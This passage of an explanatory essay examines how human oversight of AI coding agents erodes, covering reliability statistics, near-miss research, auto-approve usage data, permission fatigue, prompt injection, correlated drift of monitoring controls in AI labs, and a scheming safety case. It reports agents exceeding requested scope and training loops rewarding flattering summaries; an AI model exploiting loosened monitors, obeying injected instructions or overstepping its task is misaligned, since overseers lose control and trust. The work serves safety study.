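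A more generous starting belief allows for the possibility that the system has no faults. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the conservative forecast under this belief falls as the required period of future operation gets longer, but it levels off at the probability that the software is free of faults. If testers have already seen a failure, they know that the software has faults, and the forecast for a long enough period falls to zero.

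Each failure also increases the number of runs needed to demonstrate a given level of reliability. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* includes a Bayesian table in which 297 clean runs are enough for 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of runs will succeed. With one failure, the requirement rises to 472 runs, and with two, to 626. Even a claim of 90 percent success requires 27 clean runs, three more than the shuttle had completed before the *Challenger* accident.

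Testing is impractical for demonstrating very low failure rates. Aviation regulators expect the most critical aircraft systems to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this through operation alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, so a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have to fly nonstop for more than 340 years. Butler and Finelli made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). People who cite only the operating record for a claim of extreme safety are therefore assuming most of that safety. The claim needs other support, such as a proof about the design or an independent safeguard.

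### When the trials are not alike

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate and independent trials. The shuttle met neither condition well. The stronger leak checks made O-ring damage more common, so the first nine flights were weak evidence about later ones. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), an analysis by NASA staff, found that the shuttle's risk changed in steps instead of falling smoothly with experience. Risk could also rise, for example when NASA gave up safety margin for performance.

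How much a safe record proves depends on how closely the past trials resemble the next one, as the weather on the morning of the *Challenger* launch shows. All 24 earlier flights were safe, but only four of them had joints at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below. Four safe flights put an upper limit of 53 percent on the failure rate. Only one flight had been as cold as 53 degrees, and a single success cannot rule out a failure rate of 95 percent. NASA had no flights near the 31 degrees of launch day, so the record was no evidence that launching in such cold was safe.

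Trials also add little evidence when they closely resemble each other. An agent that performs the same nightly backup 1,000 times has shown that it can do that backup, and the thousandth success adds very little. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares an assessor who assumes that tests are independent with a sceptic who doubts it and reads the evidence as conservatively as her prior beliefs allow. Both start about equally confident that the software meets its target. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor approaches certainty, but the sceptic's confidence rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. This is because an unreliable system whose successes come in clusters could also produce a very long clean run, and the sceptic gives this explanation more weight as the run gets longer.

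*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) identifies an exception for safety systems simple enough that they might have no faults, such as those that shut down a nuclear reactor. For these systems, more tests without failures cannot lower the sceptic's confidence, which rises towards a limit below 100 percent. An AI agent that handles open-ended requests is unlikely to qualify, because nobody could plausibly claim that it never makes a mistake.

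Changes to an AI agent often break the assumption of a constant failure rate. A new model may make different mistakes from the old one, even if it makes fewer of them. A new task may involve situations that never arose before. A new permission can make the same behaviour more damaging, since an agent that occasionally deletes the wrong file does much more harm once it can reach a customer database. In each case, the team has few or no trials of the new arrangement, however long its record with the previous one.

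Reducing oversight also changes the system. If engineers must approve every action and nothing goes wrong, they have tested the agent and its supervisors together. To learn how the agent would behave alone, they also need to count how often they refused or corrected it. A month without incidents or refusals is some reason to relax oversight. If they had no incidents but refused forty actions, they have good evidence that the approvals were necessary. A manager who sees only the number of incidents could not tell these two months apart.

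The record also depends on what people count as a failure. By the designers' original standard, field joints had failed on seven of the 24 flights before *Challenger*. Surviving those seven flights is weak evidence about the danger of each failure, since the upper limit on the chance of disaster after seven clean trials is 35 percent. Feynman made the comparison with Russian roulette, in which someone who spins the cylinder of a six-shot revolver before each of seven turns has a 28 percent chance of surviving them all.

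### How less review produces clean months

People who review an AI agent's work create part of the record they later judge. In an invented example, an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, of which an average of five are harmful, with random variation from month to month. Engineers review a random sample and recognize every harmful action in it, but nobody notices harm in the actions they don't review.

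| Share of actions reviewed | Chance of a month with no harm noticed | Average wait for such a month | Upper limit on harmful actions per month after a clean month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 2.7 months | 15 |
| 10% | 61% | 1.6 months | 30 |
| 5% | 78% | 1.3 months | 60 |

The agent is equally dangerous in every row, and the second column is calculated from the average number of harmful actions in the sample. When reviewers check a fifth of the actions, the average is one, and the chance of finding none is *e*^−1, or 37 percent. When they check a twentieth, the average is a quarter, and the chance is *e*^−0.25, or 78 percent.

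Suppose the team halves the share of actions it reviews after each clean month. On average, it waits nearly three months for the first cut but little more than a month and a half for the second. Each cut makes the next likely to come sooner. After about four and a half months, on average, the team has gone from reviewing a fifth of the actions to reviewing a twentieth. The engineers could apply the same rule with the same care every month, without becoming more tolerant of risk, and still end up missing nearly all the harm.

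A rule that also doubles review after any month in which the team finds harm does not fully solve the problem, because the outcome depends on the starting review rate. Above a rate of about 14 percent, the team finds harm in most months, so review tends to rise. Below that rate, most months are clean and review tends to fall further. If one busy month pushes the rate below the threshold, it may keep falling.

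The last column gives the correct reading of the same months. A clean sample of 2,000 actions is consistent with up to about 15 harmful actions among the 10,000, while a clean sample of 500 is consistent with up to 60. As a team reviews fewer actions, clean months become more frequent, but each one is weaker evidence. A team that recorded this upper limit instead of the number of harms it found would see its uncertainty grow as it cut review.

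Unlike the reviewers in the illustration, real reviewers miss errors. If they recognize only half of the harmful actions they see, reviewing 20 percent of actions gives the same 61 percent chance of a clean month as reviewing 10 percent perfectly. But engineers can concentrate on actions that look risky, and some harms, such as a crashed website, become apparent without any review. The illustration applies best to harms that are hard to notice, such as a security flaw that nobody exploits for a year.

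### Near misses that reassure and near misses that alarm

A team that understood the statistics would learn from its near misses, because they happen more often than disasters and contain information about the same danger. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that organizations find this hard because people tend to judge a near miss as a success and feel safer after it. In one of their experiments, students managed a simulated vehicle day by day, with estimates of the damage to its wheels and payoffs that depended on the result. All of them saw data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. The study *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* summarizes near-miss research as finding that people perceive less risk and take more risks after a near miss.

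Similar effects appeared with natural disasters. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people with information about a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. The researchers suspected that people mistake good luck for resilience.

A near miss can lead to complacency or to action, and Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) set out to explain when each happens in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. They limited the term to good outcomes that depended on chance, which excluded disasters averted by a last-minute heroic effort. Their scenarios included a cruise, a household facing a hurricane, and an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. Writing in Crisis Response Journal, they explain that a "resilient" near miss makes the system seem able to withstand the threat,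 while a "vulnerable" one makes people notice how easily it could have failed. If a tree happens to stop a mudslide just short of a house, the owner can conclude either that the house is safe or that only the tree saved it.

*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) tested the difference with a hurricane threat. Some participants learned of an earlier harmless near miss, some learned of one with conspicuous negative details, and others were told of neither. Those who learned of the harmless near miss were less likely to take protective measures than either of the other groups. Their general willingness to take risks was the same, but they felt more optimistic, which accounted for at least part of the effect.

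People can also read NASA's cold flight of January 1985 both ways, taking the backup seal that held as a sign of either safety or a narrow escape. Similarly, after the imaginary software team restored the wrongly deleted folder from a backup, the engineers could take this as proof that their backups work, or ask which folders have no backup.

### Whether the reassurance is a mistake

Feeling safer after a lucky escape can be reasonable. A homeowner whose roof has survived three hurricanes has some evidence that it is strong. Feeling safer is clearly a mistake only if the person already knows the risk and the escape adds no information.

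In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2015) told participants the probability of a hurricane and the size of the loss, and that neither would change from one period to the next. The weather in one period therefore gave participants no new information about the hurricane risk in the next. Wharton's *Insuring against catastrophic risks* (2023) describes two online experiments on such choices, with 1,346 people in Florida and 1,041 Dutch homeowners. In the Florida experiment, 31 percent of participants switched between being insured and uninsured at least once. Some may have switched out of curiosity or boredom, and the figure combines people who dropped insurance with people who bought it. It still suggests that many people revise their protection for reasons other than a change in the odds, although most participants kept their original choice.

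Evidence from real hazards is less consistent than the laboratory results. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* cites research finding that residents who came through California's Loma Prieta earthquake without much damage tended to assume that the aftershocks would spare them too. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, reviews earlier research in which some farmers became more cautious after a near miss, while others took it as a sign that they had the danger under control. Some evidence suggests that this caution fades with time.

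Most of these studies also test individuals who read a short scenario and decide for themselves. An engineering organization keeps records, employs specialists and can investigate an incident for months, so it could in principle correct its members' mistakes. NASA did all of this and still accepted the O-ring damage, but one case cannot show what is typical.

### What airlines learn

Airlines provide a better test because many companies face the same hazards and keep records for years. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used data on US commercial aviation from 1990 to 2007, covering 64 airlines according to The Enterprise, a business newspaper. They used a fixed-effects Poisson regression, a method for counts of rare events that compares each airline with its own past, so an airline that was always careful does not distort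 the result.

Airlines became safer after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after incidents without a clear warning of serious danger. In Newswise's examples, airlines paid attention to fire on board and ice on the wings, which had led to accidents in the past. They looked less closely at events that had not yet caused an accident, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been standing still.

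These results show that organizations do not always become complacent after a near miss. Commercial airlines learned from some near misses while under constant pressure on costs and schedules. But the incidents they neglected matter most for norm drift. An anomaly that has never caused a disaster is easy to treat as routine, as O-ring erosion and foam loss were until each destroyed a shuttle.

Airlines are also unusually well placed to learn from incidents. Madsen told Newswise that they pay more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world. Studies he cites in The Enterprise found that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of flights, so an airline could not investigate every error thoroughly, just as a software team could not investigate every odd command from an agent. The study cannot show how much airlines would have learned from each incident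 they neglected. It was also observational, so something else that changed at the same time could explain part of the pattern.

### When a clean record justifies less oversight

A rational supervisor relaxes after a good record, because never relaxing would treat experience as worthless. How far to relax depends on how much damage a mistake would do. Suppose that the software team's engineers read 600 proposed commands in January and found none harmful. The upper limit on the rate of harmful commands is then about 0.5 percent, or 50 in a month of 10,000 commands. If the commands only edit files that an engineer can restore in ten minutes, repairing the damage at that limit would take about eight hours a month. Approving all 10,000 at five seconds each would take about fourteen hours, so even at the upper limit the team should stop approving these edits one by one.

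The same 600 commands cannot justify unsupervised payments or deletions of customer data. The January commands included nothing similar, and a single mistake could cost more than years of approvals. The team needs either a much longer record of such actions or a safeguard that limits the damage, such as a spending cap or a delay during which someone can cancel.

Supervisors can also build up the record in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for self-driving cars called confidence bootstrapping, in which operators base the extent of deployment on a conservative estimate of how likely the cars are to run without failure over a limited future period. They start with a small deployment and expand it as safe operation strengthens the estimate. For an agent, this would mean allowing unsupervised work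 roughly in proportion to the length of the relevant record. After 1,000 clean actions of one kind, another 1,000 would include an expected three harmful ones at the upper limit, and another 100,000 would include 300.

An agent's record may still be evidence of safety after its model changes. The same paper cites work on when safe operation before a change can support claims about safety after it. One line of that work assumes that the change was an improvement, and another relies on prior confidence that the software has no faults. Engineers who want to apply an agent's record to its successor would have to defend a similar assumption, for instance by running both models on the same tasks and comparing their mistakes.

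Relaxing oversight is an error when people ignore these limits or let the reduced oversight hide evidence against relaxing it. In the example, a quiet March is weaker evidence of safety than a quiet January, because the engineers reviewed less in March and were less likely to notice harm.

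## How users' oversight of AI agents changes with experience

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" that Mitchell and colleagues now apply to AI agents. The more a system can do by itself, the less its operators practise the work and keep track of the situation, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

Automation complacency is the tendency to watch an automated system less closely than one should because it usually works. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. A developer who approves an agent's commands while answering email is in a similar position, and years of programming experience may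 do little to prevent complacency.

### Attention and the rule about attention

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause and also examined how Uber had organized the job. Some months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two operators to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and left nobody else in the car to notice if she stopped watching. Managers could check recordings of the operators afterwards but rarely did.

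The operator's attention lapsed while the rule still required her to watch the road, whereas Uber had changed a rule when it decided that one person was enough. Similarly, an engineer who approves a coding agent's command without reading it may agree, if asked, that she should have read it, while one who turns on auto-approve has changed her standard. Lapses can also lead to a changed standard. If nobody checks whether operators are watching, everyone can come to expect only as much attention as operators happen to give.

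### Rehberger's warning

In his December 2025 essay, Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to companies that build and use AI agents. He wrote that language models are unreliable because their output varies and attackers can manipulate them through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. Companies nevertheless let this output trigger consequential actions, he wrote, and because this usually goes well, they lower their guard or drop human oversight. In a passage that Willison quotes, Rehberger says they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

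An uneventful record is even weaker evidence of safety against prompt injection than it was for the shuttle, because attackers wait for a valuable target, while the shuttle's rubber seals and foam failed for physical reasons. A year without a successful attack may mean that the agent can resist one, or that it had access to nothing worth stealing. If the agent then gets access to a company's payments, attackers have a new reason to try, and the previous year is weak evidence of what will happen.

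Willison had also worried for some time that people might not care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case in which it caused real economic harm. His worry resembles Madsen and colleagues' finding that airlines improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious.

Rehberger and Willison know the security of these systems well, but the passages Willison quotes describe a pattern without measuring it. The comparison with NASA is also imperfect, because NASA had written its own rule against O-ring erosion, while many users of coding agents started with an approval rule chosen by the vendor. A user who turns that rule off in the second week may never have accepted it as a standard, in which case turning it off is not normalization of deviance.

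### What Claude Code's users did

Usage records can at least show whether people relax their oversight. Miles McCain, Thomas Millar and colleagues analysed millions of interactions with Anthropic's models for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, the company's study that found the gradual move towards auto-approve. Some interactions came through Anthropic's API, the interface other companies use to build their own agents, where the researchers could examine only single actions. In Claude Code, they could follow whole sessions. They divided each session into turns, which begin when the agent starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

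| Measure | Earlier or less experienced | Later or more experienced | What the figures compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% | Over 40% | Users with fewer than 50 sessions and users with 750 |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% | Users with about 10 sessions and more experienced users |
| 99.9th percentile of turn length | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes | Autumn 2025 and early January 2026 |
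| Median turn length | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds | The same months, with a range of 40 to 55 seconds |
| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff | 5.4 | 3.3 | August and December 2025 |

Turn length grew mainly at the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. Nearly every lower percentile stayed about the same. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. McCain and colleagues suspect that this was because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Neither explanation involves users deciding to supervise more closely.

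The longest turns grew steadily longer through several model releases. McCain and colleagues argue that their length should have jumped with each release if better models alone had caused the growth. They suggest that frequent users were building trust and taking on more ambitious tasks while the product improved. They conclude that the models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

But the smooth growth also counts slightly against the idea that users based their trust in each model on its own record. Users who relied on the old model's record would have had reason to watch a new one more closely for a while, and if many had done so, the longest turns might have dipped after each release. The steady rise suggests that people carried their confidence over from one model to the next. They may have been right to, since they could reasonably expect the new model to be better. An average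 over all users could also hide caution among some of them.

### Clicking yes

Anthropic has published two figures for how often users approve individual permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published around the time the mode launched in March 2026, gives 93 percent. In August, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it gave 97 percent. The increase is poor evidence that users became more careless, because Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either figure, and users had meanwhile gained other ways to avoid prompts they found pointless.

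Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users click through by reflex. But a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if an agent proposed one harmful command in a hundred, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99 percent. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they do not agree to everything. A plan gives them more to disagree about than a command does, though. A developer might reject a plan because she prefers another design, but she would seldom object to a command that runs the tests.

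An experiment gives better evidence of inattention. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was a coding study. The vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The rule had not changed, and the sessions were too short for anyone to forget an earlier standard. The drop is consistent with complacency or fatigue.

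The low refusal rate may exaggerate how careless people are at work, because the testers were using a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic ran the study to compare human review with its own product, auto mode. It does not say whether the vendor randomly assigned when the dangerous command appeared. If the timing was not random, testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others in ways other than fatigue.

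Fatigue can also lead users to grant standing permission. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of a different permission system, screened 16 people before its experiment. Three reported reading permission prompts carefully, and 13 used the answer "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. That answer also removes future prompts, including ones the user would have read when less tired.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules covered whole programming languages. A rule allowing any command that starts Python, for example, in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. Saving a rule takes a moment,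 and the rule stays in force until someone remembers to remove it. Oversight can therefore loosen as rules accumulate, even if the user's idea of safe behaviour has not changed.

Some people who turn on automatic approval know it is risky. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. According to the study, these users accept the risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Users who knowingly accept a risk to avoid tedious work have not normalized it in Vaughan's sense. In 31 cases, the prompt was uninformative. Someone asked to approve a command that runs a setup script cannot tell from the command what the script will do. Since the study collected only mishaps, it cannot show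 how often automatic approval leads to them.

Anthropic used evidence of careless approval to justify making auto mode the default in August. In the experiment, which compared auto mode with inattentive reviewers, its classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that both it and the testers had seen. Anthropic had conceded in its earlier post that anyone who carefully approved every action would arguably be worse off with auto mode, because the classifier at that time missed 17 percent of a small set of dangerous actions from real sessions. The standard for human review had become what tired users actually do, which is lower than what the approval rule was meant to achieve. The comparison is still reasonable for people who would otherwise click through or bypass every check. Gusto, for example, adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks,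 so the change may have added a check for them.

### Drift, trust or closer watching

The increase in auto-approve is consistent with all the main explanations. Users may have grown used to the risk, learned from experience that the agent could be trusted with more freedom, or stopped approving individual actions so they could watch the work as a whole. The other figures are more useful for distinguishing between these explanations.

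Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff intervened less often in Claude Code's work, while its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is evidence that the agent earned their trust, since one would expect both changes if it needed less help. But McCain and colleagues had Claude judge the tasks' difficulty and whether they succeeded. A successful session can also leave behind a security flaw, so these results are better evidence of the agent's usefulness than of its safety.

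The rise in interruptions supports the idea that users moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent, since users who had stopped paying attention would not interrupt more often. McCain and colleagues argue that new users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to stop the agent mid-turn, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. They conclude that experienced users are not necessarily giving up oversight.

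Users' reasons for interrupting weaken this conclusion. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent of interruptions came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. These users were following the work, but mostly to get the result they wanted, so their interruptions do not show that they would have noticed a dangerous command.

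A longer turn also gives the user more time to interrupt. Suppose a new user's turns last one minute and an experienced user's last three. If the new user interrupts 5 percent of turns and the experienced user 9 percent, the new user steps in once every 20 minutes of agent work and the experienced user about once every 33. The experienced user would interrupt a larger share of turns but step in less often for the same amount of work. McCain and colleagues add that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

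The users who interrupt may also be different people from those who auto-approve. If 40 percent of experienced users approved everything automatically and never interrupted, the other 60 percent would need to interrupt only 15 percent of their turns to bring the overall rate to 9 percent, assuming everyone took the same number of turns. One group would then be supervising more closely while the other had stopped supervising. Averages by experience level would look the same if the same users did both.

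Norm drift would lead users not only to use auto-approve more, but also to keep it on when they move to riskier work. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same users across different kinds of tasks and ask how risky they thought each one was. Data from the API, which come somewhat closer to such a test, show that people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. This suggests that oversight does not increase with difficulty. But complex work need not be dangerous, and McCain and colleagues point out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Human involvement was probably lower than these figures, since Claude classified the data and sometimes reported a human where there was none.

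### Who gets to 750 sessions

The figures on experience cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and McCain and colleagues published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Most people who try a tool do not use it that often, and those who did probably differed from casual users from the start, in their jobs, their skill or their willingness to let software run unattended.

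The rise in auto-approve could therefore occur even if nobody changed their habits. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always auto-approve and the other 800 never do. Constant prompts annoy the second group, and many of them leave. If 100 of the first group and 150 of the second are still there months later, the share who auto-approve has risen from 20 to 40 percent. Dropouts probably don't account for the whole increase, but the averages cannot show how much they contributed.

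The effects of experience are also hard to separate from those of time, because a user's 750th session took place months after their first, often with a newer model and an improved program. Claude Code's original default also made new users look more cautious than they were, since some had not yet found the setting they wanted. Anthropic changed the default in August 2026, and new users now look less cautious than they are, because those who never open the settings have few actions to approve.

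*Hedwig* (2026), which presents a coding agent that adjusts its own autonomy, offers some direct evidence that individuals change. It began with a survey of 21 software engineers, who were frustrated by having to choose how much freedom to give an agent. The amount of oversight they wanted also changed over time. The researchers therefore designed Hedwig to ask less about familiar work and to tighten oversight again on unfamiliar work, which is how earned trust should work. But the design reflects what the researchers thought engineers needed, so it doesn't show how engineers behave with ordinary permission settings.

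### What users and companies report

Usage logs cannot record why people check less, so researchers have also asked users directly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants varied their oversight with the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some chose not to check low-stakes output. Under time pressure, they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had done it. Others realized only afterwards that they had not checked properly. The same person could choose to check less in one situation and not notice doing so in another, so it would be misleading to classify people as either aware or unaware of their lapses.

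One participant called using AI tools a tradeoff and said that people who did not use them would fall behind those who did. Given this competitive pressure, the participant thought not using the tools was worse, but did not claim that using them was safe.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust. People may approve out of habit or fatigue, or because they need to keep moving. Several participants also described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to do. An agent allowed to edit every file in a project can rewrite ten files when the user wanted one changed. A user could then read every permission prompt and still fail to control what the agent did.

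People who hand over more work to AI agents may still have conditions for doing so. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, recruited through a community channel and Prolific, a service that finds participants for research. Most wanted agents to complete their work reliably. More than half said that before giving agents more autonomy, they wanted it to be bounded, observable and reversible. These answers suggest that developers still think about risk, although people can state a condition and still click past the prompt meant to enforce it.

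JumpCloud, which sells software for managing the access of employees and AI agents, reported in *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who’s Governing Them?* that the share of organizations requiring human review before high-risk AI actions fell from 40 to 25 percent in the six months after a survey in late 2025. The share allowing full autonomy rose from 11 to 26 percent. The company surveyed 800 IT leaders, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom, at organizations with 200 to 2,500 employees that mainly used Google Workspace.

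JumpCloud warns that such trends are only directional, because the two surveys used different questions, answer options and samples. Its press release, *New Study* (2026), repeats the drop without the warning, under a headline stating that most organizations had abandoned human oversight.

The earlier numbers match those in JumpCloud's *The Agentic IAM Pulse Report* (2026), which surveyed 261 people. Chance alone would rarely produce a 15-point drop between samples of these sizes, but a change in the questions could. Human review, automated review afterwards and full autonomy account for 95 percent of the answers in the later survey but about 86 percent in the earlier one, which apparently offered another option that some respondents chose. The earlier report also puts human approval at 52 percent in the United States and 64 percent in the United Kingdom, which cannot average 40 percent,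 so the report must use more than one measure of approval.

Comparing groups within the earlier survey avoids the problem that the questions changed between surveys. Of the organizations still testing agents, 48 percent required human approval before high-risk actions, compared with 29 percent of those using agents in business-critical work. JumpCloud concludes that oversight declines where the stakes are highest. But these were different organizations, and those that insist on approving everything may take longer to move beyond testing, so the comparison cannot show that any of them relaxed its rule. The independent surveys of developers cannot confirm the six-month fall either, because they covered individual habits and needs, not company policy over time.

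### How agents can weaken their supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues doubt an assumption behind most of these explanations, that users could supervise an agent closely if they wanted to. They argue that agents, as companies now build them, weaken the abilities that oversight requires, because users who have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives or do the work themselves become worse at judging the agent's work. In the paper's phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". If so, oversight can decline even when people's idea of good oversight stays the same.

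Users take shortcuts when they have too much information to review. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This makes the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code harder to interpret. Reading the plan carefully and then letting the agent work may be a sensible use of limited attention, but it fails when the agent departs from the plan.

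The paper also describes a possible feedback loop between users and the companies that train the models:

1. A tired user approves an agent's action because the explanation reads well.
2. The developer treats the approval as evidence that the agent did good work.
3. Training on such evidence makes the agent better at producing confident, easy summaries.
4. The next user finds even less reason to look closely.

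This loop can arise without anyone intending it, whenever a developer uses approval to measure the quality of work and users approve without checking. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and offer evidence for only parts of it, such as research showing that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. The loop would make norm drift harder to notice, because the agent's work would appear to deserve the trust users gave it.

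One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize partway through a longer plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The rise in interruptions among Claude Code users gives the objection some support, because it suggests that experienced people change how they supervise and don't just supervise less.

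However, software may be the easiest field in which to adapt. McCain and colleagues point out that people can test and compare code before releasing it, whereas in some fields checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. Even in software, developers may lose that expertise. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". A developer in that position who went back to reading every change might no longer understand the code well enough to judge it.

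## Warning signs and oversight inside AI laboratories

AI companies use agents to write their own code and run their own experiments. Some of these agents can change the systems that train, test and monitor later models, so weaker oversight of them could weaken a company's other safeguards. Outsiders rarely see how companies supervise this work. Two studies from 2026 therefore used published documents to examine how oversight inside a laboratory might decline.

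### Controls that loosen together

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three methods from safety engineering to an imaginary AI company whose staff use a coding agent. They based the company's safeguards largely on public material from Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked how people could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

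Analysts use one of the methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to find how an accident could happen without any single part failing. They divide the work into activities that vary a little from day to day and trace how the variations could combine. In the imaginary company, a developer gives the agent a task, the agent writes and runs code, automated checks and a human reviewer decide whether to accept the code, and a monitoring system examines the session afterwards. The company's policies govern all four activities by determining what the agent may do, what the reviewer must check and when the monitor raises an alarm.

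Carlucci and colleagues predict that these controls will loosen over weeks and months through changes that each seem reasonable:

- Staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, and the exceptions accumulate.
- They remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem.
- The review requirements stay the same while the number of code changes grows.
- Nobody rewrites the agent's standing instructions when a new model replaces the old one.

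Suppose a monitoring rule is meant to detect an event that happens once every five years on average. The rule has an 82 percent chance of catching nothing in its first year, so a team that deletes rules every January if they caught nothing the year before will probably delete it before the event occurs. Or suppose two reviewers have a combined 20 hours a week. They can spend twelve minutes on each of 100 changes or three minutes on each of 400, and either way they meet the requirement that a person review every change.

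Carlucci and colleagues call the pattern "correlated control drift", because the same pressures (productivity, tiredness with alerts and growing trust) push every control in the same direction. If harmful changes have to get past three independent checks that each miss one in ten, one in a thousand gets through. If each check comes to miss three in ten, 27 in a thousand get through, although the person in charge of any one check would see its misses only triple. If the checks also start to miss the same changes, as many as 300 in a thousand could get through.

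Rasmussen had already argued that workers cannot see which defences other departments have allowed to weaken. Carlucci and colleagues add that an AI company's defences may all depend on policies that nobody is clearly responsible for maintaining. They used a second method to examine the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, along with related regulation. They found controls such as access limits and sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what an agent can reach), but no named person or team responsible for keeping the underlying policies up to date. Reviewers judge code changes one at a time, so nobody is responsible for assessing their cumulative effect. The documents also name someone who may temporarily widen an agent's deployment before an audit, but nobody with the matching power to narrow it. If companies really work this way, their rules favour wider deployment, whatever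 their staff regard as normal. Carlucci and colleagues caution that these roles may exist without appearing in public documents.

Two of their other predictions resemble ideas from earlier research on drift. The first is that as an agent writes more of a company's tests and documentation, reviewers will increasingly judge its new work against its old work, so any consistent bias it has will become part of the standard. This baseline can shift even if no reviewers retire. The second is that when the company installs a more capable model, controls that suited the old one may suddenly become inadequate, although nobody has relaxed them.

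The third method deals with shutdown orders that come too late. Someone may decide to shut down an agent only after it has done harm, because the decision procedure is slow or the warning was delayed in reaching the person who could act.

The company in this analysis is hypothetical. Carlucci and colleagues applied the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which is meant for observing people at work, to descriptions of how companies intend to work. They used a language model to help suggest candidate patterns and discarded some that did not hold up. They write that they have not confirmed that any of the patterns occurs in practice. Even if a company found all four kinds of loosening in its records, it would not know whether norms had changed, because tired or overloaded staff who still believed in the original standard could produce the same records.

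### A weakness that a later model could exploit

The second study, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), examines a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both a top human's skill at avoiding detection and some awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

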